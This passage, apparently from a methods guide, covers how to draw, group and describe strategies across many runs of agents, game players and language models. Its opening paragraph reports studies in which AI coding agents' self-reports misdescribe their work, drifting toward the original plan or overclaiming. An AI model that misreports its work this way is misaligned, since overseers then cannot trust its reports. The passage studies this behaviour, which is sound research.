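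There is good evidence that agents misdescribe their own work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), agents' reports referred to only about one action in eleven. The reports also drifted toward the original plan, more so when the agent had strayed further from it. A tree drawn from such reports would make a run look closer to its plan than it was. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up more than a fifth of the misalignment episodes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a report can misdescribe the work even when the task succeeds.

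Even so, a tree can be more accurate than a final summary. Six people then used Atlas in their own work for about a week. One of them thought, from the agent's chat summary, that an experiment had run successfully, but then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. An agent's turn-by-turn notes may preserve details that it later leaves out, much as people report more while they work than afterwards.

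It is safest to draw the tool calls, files and dependencies first, and then add the agent's reasons in a different colour. Each reason needs checking against the log, just like the claims in a final write-up. If the log doesn't support a reason, it should be labelled "reason given by the agent" until someone finds better evidence. For an important run, a second person can draw the tree from the actions without reading the agent's messages. The two people can then use the replay to check any branch that appears in only one tree.

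## Drawing many runs together to find recurring strategies

A drawing of one evening's cooking can show that the cook turned the oven down at six, but not whether she does so every night. Drawing many runs together lets a researcher see which routes recur, which are rare, and where the successful runs diverged from the failed ones. But thirty drawings laid on top of each other would be unreadable, so every method of combining runs has to ignore some of the differences between them.

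### Merging identical situations

In a *state graph*, each node is a state and each link is an action that leads from one state to another. Runs that reach the same state share a node, and nodes that more runs reach are larger.

In *Gameplay Analysis through State Projection*, Andersen, Liu and colleagues (2010) drew such graphs with a program called Playtracer. They tried it on Space Rescue, a game about fractions where players place pieces on a grid to bend and split laser beams until the right fraction of the beam reaches each target. A state records which piece is on which square. On one level, 19 of 35 players passed through a state in which they tried to hit the target from above, although the tutorial instructions were to hit it from the right. This state appeared as a large node, so someone looking at the graph could notice the mistake without having suspected it beforehand.

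Playtracer can also colour each state by the share of its visitors who went on to finish the level. On a harder level, winners and losers mostly followed similar paths, but most players who reached one particular state eventually gave up, even though they had two of the three pieces in the right places and needed one more move to win. Other groups of states on that level showed different approaches, including one in which players satisfied the first target in a way that made the second impossible to reach. Loops in the graph, where a player left a state and later came back to it, showed ideas that players had tried and dropped.

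The positions of the nodes depend on how the researcher measures the distance between states. Andersen and colleagues drew one level in three ways. Using only the number of moves between states made it hard to see how players approached the goal, and using only the distance to the goal put the states in a straight line. They settled on an equal mixture of the two. Two states that look far apart may therefore be close by another measure.

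State graphs also become cluttered as the number of states grows. Liu, Andersen and colleagues found that this made Playtracer much less useful for games of even medium complexity, and described states by selected features instead (*Feature-Based Projections for Effective Playtrace Analysis*).

A state graph also omits how each run reached a state, a problem that is harder to notice. Suppose ten cooks boil their potatoes before roasting them and ten roast them raw, and only the boiled potatoes turn out well. If the graph has a single node for "potatoes in the oven", half the runs through it lead to success and half to failure. Multiplying the shares along the route "boil, oven, success" gives ½ × ½ = ¼, when the true share is ½. The same calculation implies that a quarter of the dinners had boiled potatoes that failed, though none did. The researcher can avoid this by recording whether the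 potatoes were boiled as part of the state. Another option is to draw a tree in which runs share a node only if everything up to that point was the same, but such a tree soon has a great many branches.

In *Behavior Graphs*, Bauer, Thumm and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in their state graphs of robots and offer the tree as an alternative. A robot's camera never records the same picture twice, so their program first groups similar stretches of activity into behaviours. A model that can read images then captions each one. Each behaviour is a node, coloured from red to green by how often the runs that included it succeeded.

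They also tested whether the graphs helped people make better decisions. Eighteen participants studied 60 runs of each of three tasks, such as setting a table, and chose which extra demonstrations the robot should learn from. The researchers had already retrained the robot on each option, so they knew which choices were best. When participants could choose how to view the third task, 16 of them picked the graph over videos. They also reported 37.6% less effort with the graph, but their decisions were about as good either way. At least with 60 runs, the graph didn't show people anything they would have missed in the videos. It may help more with 6,000 runs, which are too many for anyone to watch.

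### Drawing each run as a single point

A single player is hard to follow from start to finish in a state graph with hundreds of players. *Glyph* (Nguyen, Seif El-Nasr and Canossa, 2021) therefore places a second graph beside it, the *sequence graph*, in which each node is a whole run. Identical runs share a node, which is larger when more players made that run. The distance between two nodes shows how much their runs differ. Selecting a node highlights its route in the state graph.

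Their example is the puzzle game Wuzzit Trouble. On one level the player moves a marker around a numbered wheel, starting at 0, and has to collect keys at 19 and 51. There are three cogs, with 3, 8 and 13 teeth. Each turn of a cog moves the marker by that many places in either direction, and one move consists of up to five turns of the same cog. The marker collects a key if it is on that number at the end of a turn. Consider three players who each finish in three moves:

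- **Run A** stops at 0, 16, 19 and 51.
- **Run B** stops at 0, 3, 19 and 51.
- **Run C** stops at 0, 39, 51 and 19.

To compare runs, Glyph measures the distance between two states as the fewest moves that would turn one into the other, in whichever direction is possible. A state includes the keys as well as the marker's position. A player can't put a key back, so a state with only the 19 key can't be reached from a state with only the 51 key, or the reverse, and the distance between them is infinite.

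Glyph then uses *dynamic time warping*, a method from speech recognition, where it can match two recordings of a word spoken at different speeds. It pairs up the states of two runs in order. Every state needs at least one partner, and a state may have several, so a slow stretch of one run can match a quick stretch of the other. Of all the possible pairings, the program finds the one with the lowest total distance. If d(sᵢ, qⱼ) is the distance between state i of one run and state j of the other, the lowest total up to that pair is

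D(i, j) = d(sᵢ, qⱼ) + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}

Runs A and B match at 0, 19 and 51. The remaining positions, 16 and 3, are one turn of the 13 cog apart, so the total is 1.

Runs A and C can't be paired stop by stop, because at the third stop A holds only the 19 key and C only the 51 key. The cheapest way around this pairs A's start with both of C's first two states:

| State in run A | State in run C | Fewest moves between them |
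|---|---|---|
| 0, no keys | 0, no keys | 0 |
| 0, no keys | 39, no keys | 1 (13 cog, three turns) |
| 16, no keys | 51, one key | 2 (to 48, then 51) |
| 19, one key | 19, both keys | 2 (to 51 and back) |
| 51, both keys | 19, both keys | 1 (8 cog, four turns) |

The total is 6, so the sequence graph puts A close to B and far from C. That seems right, since A and B collect the nearer key first and C collects the farther one first.

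However, this distance doesn't always reflect differences in strategy. Suppose a fourth player takes the same route as A but turns the cog only once per move, stopping at 0, 8, 16, 19, 27, 35, 43 and 51. Four of those stops are not in A, and each is one move from a state that is, so the distance is 4. A fifth player stops at 0, 3 and 11, then turns the 8 cog five times and collects both keys in a single move. Nguyen and colleagues call this use of repeated turns critical to learn because it saves moves. This run is only 2 away from A, so the graph would place the fifth player closer to A than the fourth, who took A's route in smaller steps.

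The real data covered about 100,000 completed levels, and the graph for one level had three groups of runs. Most players went straight to the key, some of them one step at a time, while a few collected one bonus item first and a few collected them all. Abandoned runs were mixed in with finished ones, so many players had given up on routes that others completed. Two learning scientists who tried Glyph liked moving between the two drawings but wanted to see pictures of the states. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether people's conclusions about players' strategies were correct.

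Researchers can check a drawing by going back to the runs behind it. Seif El-Nasr, Harteveld and Fombelle (2021), in *Advancing Methodology for Social Science Research Using Alternate Reality Games*, studied teams playing games. People first labelled the logged actions at a level of detail that seemed useful. Experts then reviewed a few randomly chosen runs to see whether the drawing represented them properly. Random selection matters because researchers who choose the examples themselves tend to pick those that fit the drawing.

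### Merging steps into phases

Two software agents' runs almost never match step for step, so *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares them by the kind of work each step belongs to. The paper's program, Graphectory, turns an agent's log into a graph where repeated actions share a node, so returning to an earlier action appears as a loop. It then sorts the actions into three phases: locating the fault, patching the code and validating the patch. The same command can belong to different phases. For example, running a test counts as locating before the first patch and as validating afterwards.

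The program can also shorten a run to a string of letters. Two agents using different models repaired the same fault with almost the same patch. The first agent's run was L₅P₅LPV, meaning five steps of locating, five of patching, then one each of locating, patching and validating. The second's was L₆P, meaning six steps of locating and one of patching. The second agent never validated its patch, and nobody could have known this from the patch alone.

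Liu and colleagues applied this to 4,000 runs, in which two agent frameworks, SWE-agent and OpenHands, each worked on 500 real software faults with each of four models. Runs that repaired the fault were usually shorter and nearly always ended in validation. Failed runs had more loops and often ended while the agent was still locating or patching the fault. The table lists the most common shared patterns for SWE-agent on faults that would take a person 15 to 60 minutes. The patterns ignore how long each phase lasted.

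| Model | Fault repaired | Fault not repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small | Locate, then patch and validate twice | Locate, then patch and validate three times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Locate, patch, validate | Locate, then patch and validate twice |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Locate, patch, validate | Locate, then patch and validate twice |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Locate, patch, validate, locate, validate | Locate, patch, validate, locate, validate |

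For the first three models, the link between repeated rounds and failure doesn't show that the rounds cause failure. An agent stops once its patch works, so extra rounds may just result from the first patch failing. Harder faults also led to both longer runs and more failures. The table limits this effect by comparing faults of similar difficulty, though some are still harder than others.

Claude Sonnet 4 followed the same pattern whether it succeeded or failed, and measures such as the number of loops did not distinguish the two either. The difference must lie in details that the phases leave out, such as which part of the code it chose to patch. It also had the higher success rates despite showing more of the habits that Liu and colleagues count as inefficient, such as viewing the same file repeatedly. All four models are now old, and newer ones may work differently.

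There is some evidence that the loops do harm. Liu and colleagues took 86 cases in which three of the models repeatedly got into trouble and reran them with a program that watched for loops and for skipped phases. When the program found either, it warned the agent and in most cases undid the last step. The number of repaired faults rose from about 9 to about 19. The true improvement is probably smaller, because the new runs were held to a looser standard. With the warnings, one success was enough for a fault to count as repaired, whereas without them the agent had to have repaired it in all the troubled runs that the researchers kept, of which there were at least two.

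*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) turns the method into an interactive tool. The average log has 35,664 lines, but its graph has only about 35 nodes and 50 links, and clicking on a node shows the original text. A second view shows all the runs as streams between phases. A stream is wider where more runs made the same transition, and readers can filter the view to compare successful runs with failed ones.

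Five people used the tool to find runs with particular features, such as a command repeated at least 20 times. They got 21 of 25 answers right, compared with 2 of 25 using a command-line log viewer. However, everyone used the command-line viewer first, so they had already practised when they used the new tool, and Jyu and colleagues note that the questions may favour a visual search. As in the AgentGUI quiz, the questions were about facts, not strategy.

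### Squeezing many features into two dimensions

Sometimes a researcher has hundreds of measurements of each state or run and doesn't know which matter. Methods such as *t-SNE* (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) draw each state or run as a point on a flat map and try to keep those with similar measurements close together. All the points repel each other, but the most similar ones also attract each other, and they move until the map settles.

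An early example is *Graying the black box* (2016), which mapped 120,000 states of a game-playing agent. It described each state by 512 values from the last layer of the agent's network, so states that the network represented similarly were close together on the map, even if they looked different on the screen. The researchers coloured the map by features of the game and clicked on points to see what was happening in the game at each one. Where a group of states had a clear entry and exit, they interpreted it as a skill that the agent used as a unit.

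In *Landscape of Thoughts*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made similar maps of language models answering multiple-choice questions. They split each chain of thought into steps. After each step, they measured the likelihood the model gave each possible answer, and used those measurements to place a point on the map. With Llama-3.1-70B on 50 mathematics problems, runs that ended in a wrong answer tended to settle on it early, sometimes 20% to 40% of the way through, while correct runs usually reached their answer only in the last fifth.

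This map shows how a model approaches an answer but reveals little about its method. If one run solves an equation and another tries each answer in turn, and both make answer B equally likely at the same stage, their points will land in the same place. Maps of other measurements may not even separate correct runs from incorrect ones. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) mapped the internal states of models that reason without writing words, and found only a weak difference between correct and incorrect runs in one model's t-SNE map.

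Points can also group together for reasons unrelated to strategy. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) mapped the individual actions of coding agents. Using the raw text of each action can group the points by software project, since actions in the same project share file names and vocabulary. They therefore had a language model summarise each action without those details, so that searches for a function would appear close together even in different projects. They then shaded the areas where one group of agents had more points than the others. They describe this shading as a visual guide for deciding what to read, not a statistical test.

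### When the map invents the pattern

Readers tend to assume that the gaps, sizes and distances on such a map mean something. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) tested this in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, using data whose true shape they knew. The main setting in t-SNE, *perplexity*, is roughly the number of close neighbours each point is assumed to have, and is typically between 5 and 50.

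| What the map appears to show | What the data contained |
|---|---|
| Many distinct clumps | 500 random points with no groups at all (perplexity 2) |
| Two groups of about the same size | One group ten times as spread out as the other |
| Three groups at equal distances | One pair five times as far apart as another (low perplexity) |

In the third case, a perplexity of 50 gave roughly the right distances when each group had 50 points, but no tested value did when each group had 200. Someone who concludes from such a map that strategy A is "closer" to B than to C may only be describing an effect of the perplexity setting.

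*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) shows that t-SNE can mislead even without odd settings. In one of its examples, t-SNE draws two clear groups from data in which all the points are almost equally far apart. In another, it draws a shapeless blob from data that divide easily into two groups except for one badly placed point. t-SNE does reliably show round groups that are well separated in the original data, but the number of groups on a map doesn't prove how many strategies there are.

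A sensible first check is to redraw the map with several settings and random starting positions, and to ignore any pattern that appears in only some of the maps. The remaining patterns still need checking against the original measurements. If two groups of runs look far apart on the map, runs from different groups should differ more in those measurements than runs from the same group.

Trying many settings is risky because people tend to keep the map they like. Pardos and Horodyskyj (2017), in *Analysis of Student Behaviour in Habitable Worlds Using Continuous Representation Visualization*, made 21 maps of how students moved through an online course, each with different settings in the model that turned the students' clicks into measurements. The course's instructor rated the maps and preferred those that combined patterns he already believed in with surprising but plausible ones. Pardos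 and Horodyskyj reasoned that a map that gets the known patterns right may also be right about the unknown ones. This is a reasonable way to find ideas, but with 21 maps, at least one is likely to contain a plausible surprise by chance, and the instructor's approval can't show which surprises are real.

### Hiding the real picture among fakes

Statisticians have a simple test, usually called the *lineup*, for whether a visible pattern is more than noise. It works like a police line-up, with the real picture as the suspect. Suppose a map of 200 runs seems to show the successful ones on the left and the failed ones on the right:

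1. The researcher makes 19 copies of the data and shuffles the labels "succeeded" and "failed" among the runs in each copy. This destroys any link between success and position on the map.
2. They draw all 20 maps in the same way and put the real one in a random place among the others.
3. They ask someone who has never seen the real map which of the 20 looks most different, and why.
4. They repeat this with other people.

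If success has nothing to do with position, the real map is just one more shuffled map, and a viewer will pick it 1 time in 20. The chance that at least three out of five viewers pick it, if they choose independently, is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 1 in 860. In a lineup described in *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014), 12 of 72 people picked the real plot. Most people missed it, but chance alone would have produced only about four correct picks.

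The figure of 1 in 860 slightly overstates the evidence, because people looking at the same 20 maps don't choose entirely independently. If the real map looks odd by luck, several of them may notice the same oddity. If all five always agreed, the chance would be 1 in 20. Giving each viewer a different set of shuffled maps helps, but they all still see the same real map, including anything that looks odd by luck.

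The test is easy to spoil. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) explains that the viewer must not have seen the real plot, which rules out the researcher who drew it, and that the researcher must decide beforehand how to generate the fakes. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) criticises pictures that show the real data in a different colour from the simulated data, because viewers can then tell the two apart even when there is no pattern.

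The hardest part is making fair fake maps. Shuffling the labels tests whether success is related to position on the map, but it leaves every point where it was, so it can't test whether the groups are real. To test the groups, the researcher could shuffle each measurement separately among the runs and redraw the map. But this also breaks ordinary links between measurements, such as the tendency of longer runs to have more of every kind of step. Viewers might then pick out the real map because of those links, even if it contained only one strategy. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) cites evidence that such fakes are difficult to make, and that the result also depends on the viewer's eyesight and the design of the plot.

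The fakes should also go through the same selection as the real map. If a researcher chose the most striking of 21 maps, they should also make 21 maps from each shuffled copy and put the most striking one in the lineup. If the runs come from several tasks, success may correlate with position only because the easier tasks are on the left. The researcher can rule this out by shuffling the labels only among runs of the same task. Every fake then has the same easy and hard tasks in the same places, so differences in difficulty don't help anyone pick out the real map.

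## Grouping runs and putting each strategy into words

A lineup can show that a pattern on a map is more than noise, but not what anyone did differently. A researcher who has sorted thirty evenings of cooking into two groups still has to describe each group. Nothing the cook does could prove names like "the careful evenings" and "the relaxed evenings" wrong, because "careful" could describe both a cook who looks into the oven every five minutes and one who sets a timer and leaves the door shut.

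To be testable, a description of a strategy needs to give the situation, the action and what ends the action. One such description is "Before turning on the oven, the cook works out when each dish must go in, and then keeps to those times even if a dish looks done early." Taking the chicken out early because it looks brown would count against it. It helps to write down what would contradict a description before looking at more runs.

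The same strategy can take several forms. For example, many players of the Mouselab-MDP spider game check the ends of the routes and stop when they find $48, the largest gain.

| Kind of statement | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | "Checks the far ends first and stops at a big gain" | Readers disagree about what counts as "big" |
| Logical formula | Click is on an unopened location AND at an end AND NOT after finding 48 | It can only use features that someone thought to define |
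| Procedure | "Open an end. Repeat until you find 48 or have opened them all." | It may not cover slips or interruptions |
| Runnable program | Code that shares 95% of the probability among the clicks the procedure allows and 5% among all others | The author has to settle details for which there is no evidence |

A computer can check the last three against thousands of runs, while someone has to judge whether a run fits the prose.

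### Prose and codebooks

Prose is the easiest way to describe a strategy, and it can include things that nobody recorded as a feature, such as a cook losing patience. To find out which runs fit a description, people read the runs and label them, which researchers call *coding*. They need a codebook that defines each strategy, lists which signs count and which don't, and gives a borderline example. One entry might be: "Counts back: the cook says or writes at least two start times before turning on the oven. Setting a timer is not enough." The codebook should also include a label for runs that fit none of the definitions.

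The researcher should write the codebook using one set of runs and have the coders apply it to another, because definitions tend to fit the runs they were based on. The coders should not know whether the dinner succeeded or what the researcher hopes to find. Someone who knows the dinner was a disaster may mistake an ordinary pause for confusion. Removing an AI agent's final summary also helps coders label what the agent did rather than what it claimed to have done.

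Two coders should label the same runs separately. Suppose they label 50 evenings as follows:

| | Coder B: counts back | Coder B: adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: counts back** | 40 | 4 |
| **Coder A: adjusts** | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 42 evenings, or 84%. But each coder chose "counts back" for 88% of the evenings, so they would often agree even if they handed out labels at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance,

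κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₑ = 0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79, so κ = (0.84 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79) ≈ 0.24. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The coders agreed on only two of the ten evenings that at least one of them labelled "adjusts", a problem that the 84% does not show. If they had agreed on 21 evenings of each kind, and their eight disagreements had been split evenly between the two directions, the raw agreement would still be 84%, but kappa would be 0.68.

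A language model can apply a codebook to far more runs than people can. However, the models that coded the Game of 24 recordings agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, so a researcher should have people code a sample and calculate kappa between them and the model. Running the same model twice is a poor substitute, because it may make the same mistake both times. Even a high kappa only shows that coders can apply the labels consistently, not that the labels describe the strategies used.

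### Letting a computer form the groups

A codebook needs a list of strategies to start from. In *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) tried to use the records of a war game both to group the runs and to describe each group. Their agents are old, but the study is a useful example because they knew one agent's rules and could check the descriptions against them.

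The game was a set of battles in StarCraft II. The agent's troops had to destroy an enemy command centre at the other end of the map. The centre was sometimes guarded or behind impassable ground. The troops could first capture smaller targets, including a Starport, which gave them aircraft the enemy could not shoot down. Three agents played from the same 1,000 starting positions: an "expert" that followed six handwritten rules, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and an agent that acted at random.

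At each step, a program recorded 51 features, such as whether enemies guarded the command centre and whether the troops were advancing. It then turned each game into a list of over 4,000 numbers, called an *embedding*, so that a computer could measure how similar two games were. For features of the situation, the numbers were counts that gave slightly more weight to earlier steps. For actions, they also had to capture order. For each pair of events, the program took every case where the first came before the second and averaged

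e^(−k × gap),

where the gap is the number of steps between them and k sets how quickly the score falls with distance. Sequeira and colleagues used k = 1.

In a run that goes advance, retreat, advance, attack, the two advances come three steps and one step before the attack, so "advance before attack" scores (e⁻³ + e⁻¹) / 2 ≈ 0.21. If the run goes attack, advance, retreat, advance, the score is 0, because no advance comes before the attack. Counting the actions would not distinguish these runs, since each contains two advances, one retreat and one attack.

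The expert's games lasted 152 steps on average, but with k = 1, a pair of events ten steps apart adds only about 0.00005 to the score, so the score mainly reflects what happens within a few steps. Sequeira and colleagues rescaled every number to run from 0 to 1 across the games. This preserves some differences over longer gaps, but it can make a trivial difference count as much as a large one.

The program then grouped the games by starting with each game on its own and repeatedly merging the two most similar groups. To decide when to stop, the researchers used the *Caliński–Harabasz score*. For n runs in g groups, it is

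(B / (g − 1)) / (W / (n − g)),

where B measures how far the groups' centres are from the overall centre, counting each run, and W measures how far the runs are from the centres of their own groups. Both use squared distances. Four runs at positions 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line score 200 when split into {0, 1} and {10, 11}. Splitting 0 from 1 as well lowers the score to about 100, because the small gain in closeness does not justify another group.

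Sequeira and colleagues tried two to ten groups, and four scored best for both the expert and the trained agent. They take this number as a good indication of how many different strategies an agent used, but it seems a weaker guide than that. The score can't be calculated for a single group, so this method always produces at least two, even if every run is alike. One of the trained agent's four groups contained just two games. The expert followed the same six rules in every game, and its four groups largely reflected which rules applied on the map, so they could equally be four parts of one strategy. In one group, for instance, the way to the command centre was open, and in another it was blocked and there was no Starport.

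### Reading a formula

To describe each group, Sequeira and colleagues used *temporal logic*, which adds words such as "next" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A program filled in templates with different features and checked how many games each formula fitted. One formula for the expert, with the features in plain words, was:

F(has aircraft AND X(G[0, 60](aircraft target the command centre)))

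F means "at some point", X means "from the next step", and G[0, 60] means "throughout the next 60 steps". So at some point the agent has aircraft, and from the next step the aircraft target the command centre at every step for 60 steps. This was true of every game in one group of the expert's games and of practically none of the random agent's games. The researchers could also relax G to require the action for only, say, 70% of the time.

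Many formulas are true of almost any game, so the program compared the share of the agent's games that fitted a formula, p, with the share of the random agent's games, q. If p was larger, the formula's score was

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

In one group of expert games, the command centre was gone at some point in 72% of games, compared with 4% for the random agent. That scored 1.83. In another group, there was no enemy Starport at some point in 72% of games, but this was also true of 54% of the random agent's games, so it scored only 0.07.

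The best formulas matched several of the expert's rules, including attacking with aircraft while the ground troops stayed still and attacking an unguarded command centre directly. Other matches were weak. The expert's rules depended on which side was stronger, but the formulas that linked relative strength to the next action held in only 2% or 3% of the games in their group. The researchers had also used their knowledge of the expert's rules to choose the features, which made the rules easier to find.

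The template is also flawed as a description of strategy, because F only requires the pattern to occur at least once. An agent that had aircraft many times but used them once would fit the formula. Predicting what the agent will do requires the stronger claim that it attacks with aircraft whenever it has them.

The trained agent did much worse than the expert:

| Share of games | Expert | Trained agent | Random agent |
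|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed the command centre | 52% | 13% | 4% |
| Ran out of time | 29% | 64% | 34% |
| Lost all its units | 19% | 24% | 63% |

The groups help explain why. In the largest group, 535 of the 900 games analysed, the trained agent usually tried to capture a smaller target and then wandered around the middle of the map, apparently avoiding the enemy. In 205 games, it lost all its troops attacking a smaller target. In 158, it played much like the expert, capturing the Starport and then attacking with aircraft. But the expert's aircraft targeted the command centre, while the agent's had a general order to attack whatever they met on the way. The agent also tended to pull back its ground troops, while the expert left them standing.

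Sequeira and colleagues concluded that the wandering was indecision, because a purposeful tactic would have produced a high-scoring formula. The wandering might also have been a tactic that their templates could not express.

### From clicks to instructions

Skirzyński and colleagues went a step further and turned formulas into instructions. Their program, Human-Interpret, described how 180 people played the spider game over 30 rounds each. It had a vocabulary of over 14,000 true-or-false conditions, such as whether a location was at the end of a route. The analysis ran as follows:

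1. The program groups similar sequences of clicks and builds a statistical model of each group.
2. It generates example clicks from the model and looks for a short formula that allows those clicks and rules out others. If it fails, it drops the examples that are hardest to describe and tries again.
3. It rewrites the formula as ordered steps, with conditions such as "until".
4. It replaces each condition with a phrase from a dictionary.

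Skirzyński and colleagues illustrate this with a player who opens the ends of routes until the largest gain appears. The formula for this strategy is "not observed AND an end AND NOT largest gain observed". The program turns the last condition into an "until", so the resulting instruction is to click on unopened ends until one reveals a 48, the largest gain.

The program chose the number of groups using the *Bayesian information criterion*, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra groups. Lower values are better. In an early version of the analysis, the criterion fell from 111,603 for one group to 83,913 for ten, then rose to 85,722 for seventeen. The ten groups produced only seven different descriptions because some groups shared one.

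The final version ran the program ten times and kept the strategies that came up in at least seven runs. It produced five strategies. Four matched strategies that researchers had found by hand, and together they accounted for 51% of people's planning steps. Two of these were versions of searching the ends for 48, and the other two were clicking at random and not clicking at all. The fifth strategy left out the point at which people stopped.

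Skirzyński and colleagues report a *precision* of 80%, meaning that four of the program's five strategies were correct, and a *recall* of 40%, meaning that it found four of the ten manual strategies that appeared in at least one of 21 trial runs. Those four are only 5% of all 79 manual strategies. However, the program found two of the three most common strategies, and it took about 20 days, including preparation, compared with about 120 for the manual analysis.

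The third shows how much the descriptions depend on the program's vocabulary. In about 6% of rounds, people stopped after finding the second-highest amount twice in a row. The program could not describe this because none of its 14,000 conditions referred to the second-highest amount. A description can also fit the computer's model better than it fits the people. "Do not click" matched the model of its group perfectly, but the behaviour of people in that group was only 26% as likely under this description as it would have been if they had all followed it.

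Skirzyński and colleagues judged the descriptions to be about as clear as those written by people, but they did not test this with readers. Related studies suggest that people can follow such descriptions. In *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020), a program computed a good strategy for a version of the game and drew it as a flowchart. Of the people who could see the flowchart, 58% followed the strategy on more than half of their clicks, compared with 10% of those who could not.

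People seem to follow a strategy better from ordered steps than from a flowchart. *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022) gave 21 people a flowchart and another 21 written steps for the same strategy. The group with steps got 85% of their clicks right and took 21 seconds per round, while the flowchart group got 69% right and took 32 seconds. The researchers wrote the steps by hand and replaced the game's features with colours, so nobody needed to know what the clicks were for. The experiment therefore shows that people can carry out a procedure, but it doesn't show that they understand the strategy well enough to predict what it would do on a different map. Workflows that programs extract from screen recordings are also procedures and need the same kind of test.

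### Programs that predict the next move

A runnable program makes a prediction for every situation, so a computer can score it on every move. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) searched for such programs in repeated rock-paper-scissors. The human data came from an earlier study in which 411 participants made 129,087 choices against 15 computer opponents. Each game lasted 300 rounds, and each opponent had a pattern that players could exploit. In late 2025, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B play the same opponents, and collected 90,000 choices from each model.

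The programs came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind tool in which a language model repeatedly edits code to improve its score. The first program gave each move a probability of one third. A computer fitted each new program to the data by adjusting up to ten numbers in it, then scored the program on its simplicity and on how well it predicted games not used in the fitting. The language model then edited the best programs further.

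The final programs predicted the moves of people and all four language models better than a standard kind of model from behavioural game theory. They did about as well as a neural network for people and GPT OSS 120B, and better for the other three language models. Their predictions were still far from perfect. One of the simpler programs for Gemini 2.5 Flash gave Gemini's actual moves an average probability of about 0.49, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

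The clearest difference between the programs was in how they kept track of the opponent:

| Solver | What the program tracks about the opponent | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| People, GPT OSS 120B | How often each move occurs | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Which move follows which | 9 |
| GPT 5.1 | Which move follows each pair of moves | 27 |

Suppose an opponent always plays rock, paper, scissors in that order. Each move occurs a third of the time, so the three numbers in the first row don't help predict the next move, but the nine in the second row show that paper follows rock. The program for people can probably still learn to beat this opponent, because it also stores which of its own moves have worked after the previous round's moves.

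Wang and colleagues think larger models of the opponent explain why both Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people. These three found the patterns sooner, although people eventually reached similar win rates. But the language models received a complete list of the earlier rounds before every move, while people had to remember them, which may explain part of the difference. Giving people the list, or showing the language models only the latest round and their own notes, could test this.

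Most of the 411 participants played only one game, so the program for people also describes them all together. It may therefore fit the average without matching any individual. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it describes average behaviour and that expert players might track more. They treat the programs as hypotheses about how solvers choose moves, since a program can predict a solver's moves without choosing them the same way.

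This approach may extend to other tasks. In *Modeling Strategies as Programs*, Ainooson (2024) uses automatically generated programs to study what affects the choice of strategy in visual puzzles and a block-arranging task.

### When solvers write the program themselves

In the online game Foldit, players fold virtual proteins into shapes with as little energy as possible. In *Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players*, Khatib, Cooper and colleagues (2011) let players write their methods as scripts, called recipes, which other players could run, change and share. According to *Games with a scientific purpose*, 568 players wrote 5,202 recipes in three and a half months and ran them more than 150,000 times. One recipe, Blue Fuse, became more than three times as popular as any other.

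Blue Fuse closely resembled Fast Relax, an algorithm that professional researchers had developed but not yet published. Since both were written as explicit steps, the researchers could compare the methods as well as their results. National Geographic's *Computer gamers develop problem-solving algorithm that beats scientists' best efforts* reports that Khatib added Fast Relax to Foldit so that both would run in the same software, and that Blue Fuse performed better there.

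A recipe is a verbal report that anyone can run, so it is easier to check than an interview. If the player has forgotten a step, the script will probably fail or produce a worse protein. But a recipe can only contain the part of the method that the player managed to automate. In *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists*, the winning players generally folded the protein by hand first and ran recipes towards the end. Someone who studied only their recipes would miss how they found the rough shape and when they decided it was good enough to hand to a script.

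### How much accuracy to give up

A statement that covers every exception may be too long to read, and a short one will be wrong in some cases. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by choosing the simplest program that scored within 0.005 of the best score. Many programs had similar scores but very different lengths, so choosing a simple one lost little accuracy.

They measured simplicity by *Halstead effort*, which depends on how many symbols a program contains and how many are different. The line "x = a + b" scores about 12, and "x = a + b × a" scores about 36. This is convenient for comparing thousands of programs, but it does not measure whether a reader understands them. Renaming "opponent's last move" to "q7" throughout a program would make it harder to understand without changing its score. A better test is to give someone the statement and a few new situations, and ask them to predict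 what the solver will do in each.

Extra detail can also make predictions worse. Suppose "counts back from the serving time" fits 26 of 30 evenings. The researcher could add four exceptions, such as "except on rainy Tuesdays", and fit all 30. If those four evenings were accidents, the longer statement will do no better on new evenings, and it will do worse if it wrongly predicts an exception on the next rainy Tuesday. Researchers should therefore score statements on runs that were not used to write them.

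A researcher can describe the same strategy in a sentence for readers and in a more accurate program for prediction, then read the runs where their predictions differ. If the program predicts better than the sentence mainly on evenings when two dishes need different oven temperatures, the sentence should mention temperature.

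## Comparing a solver's work with expert practice

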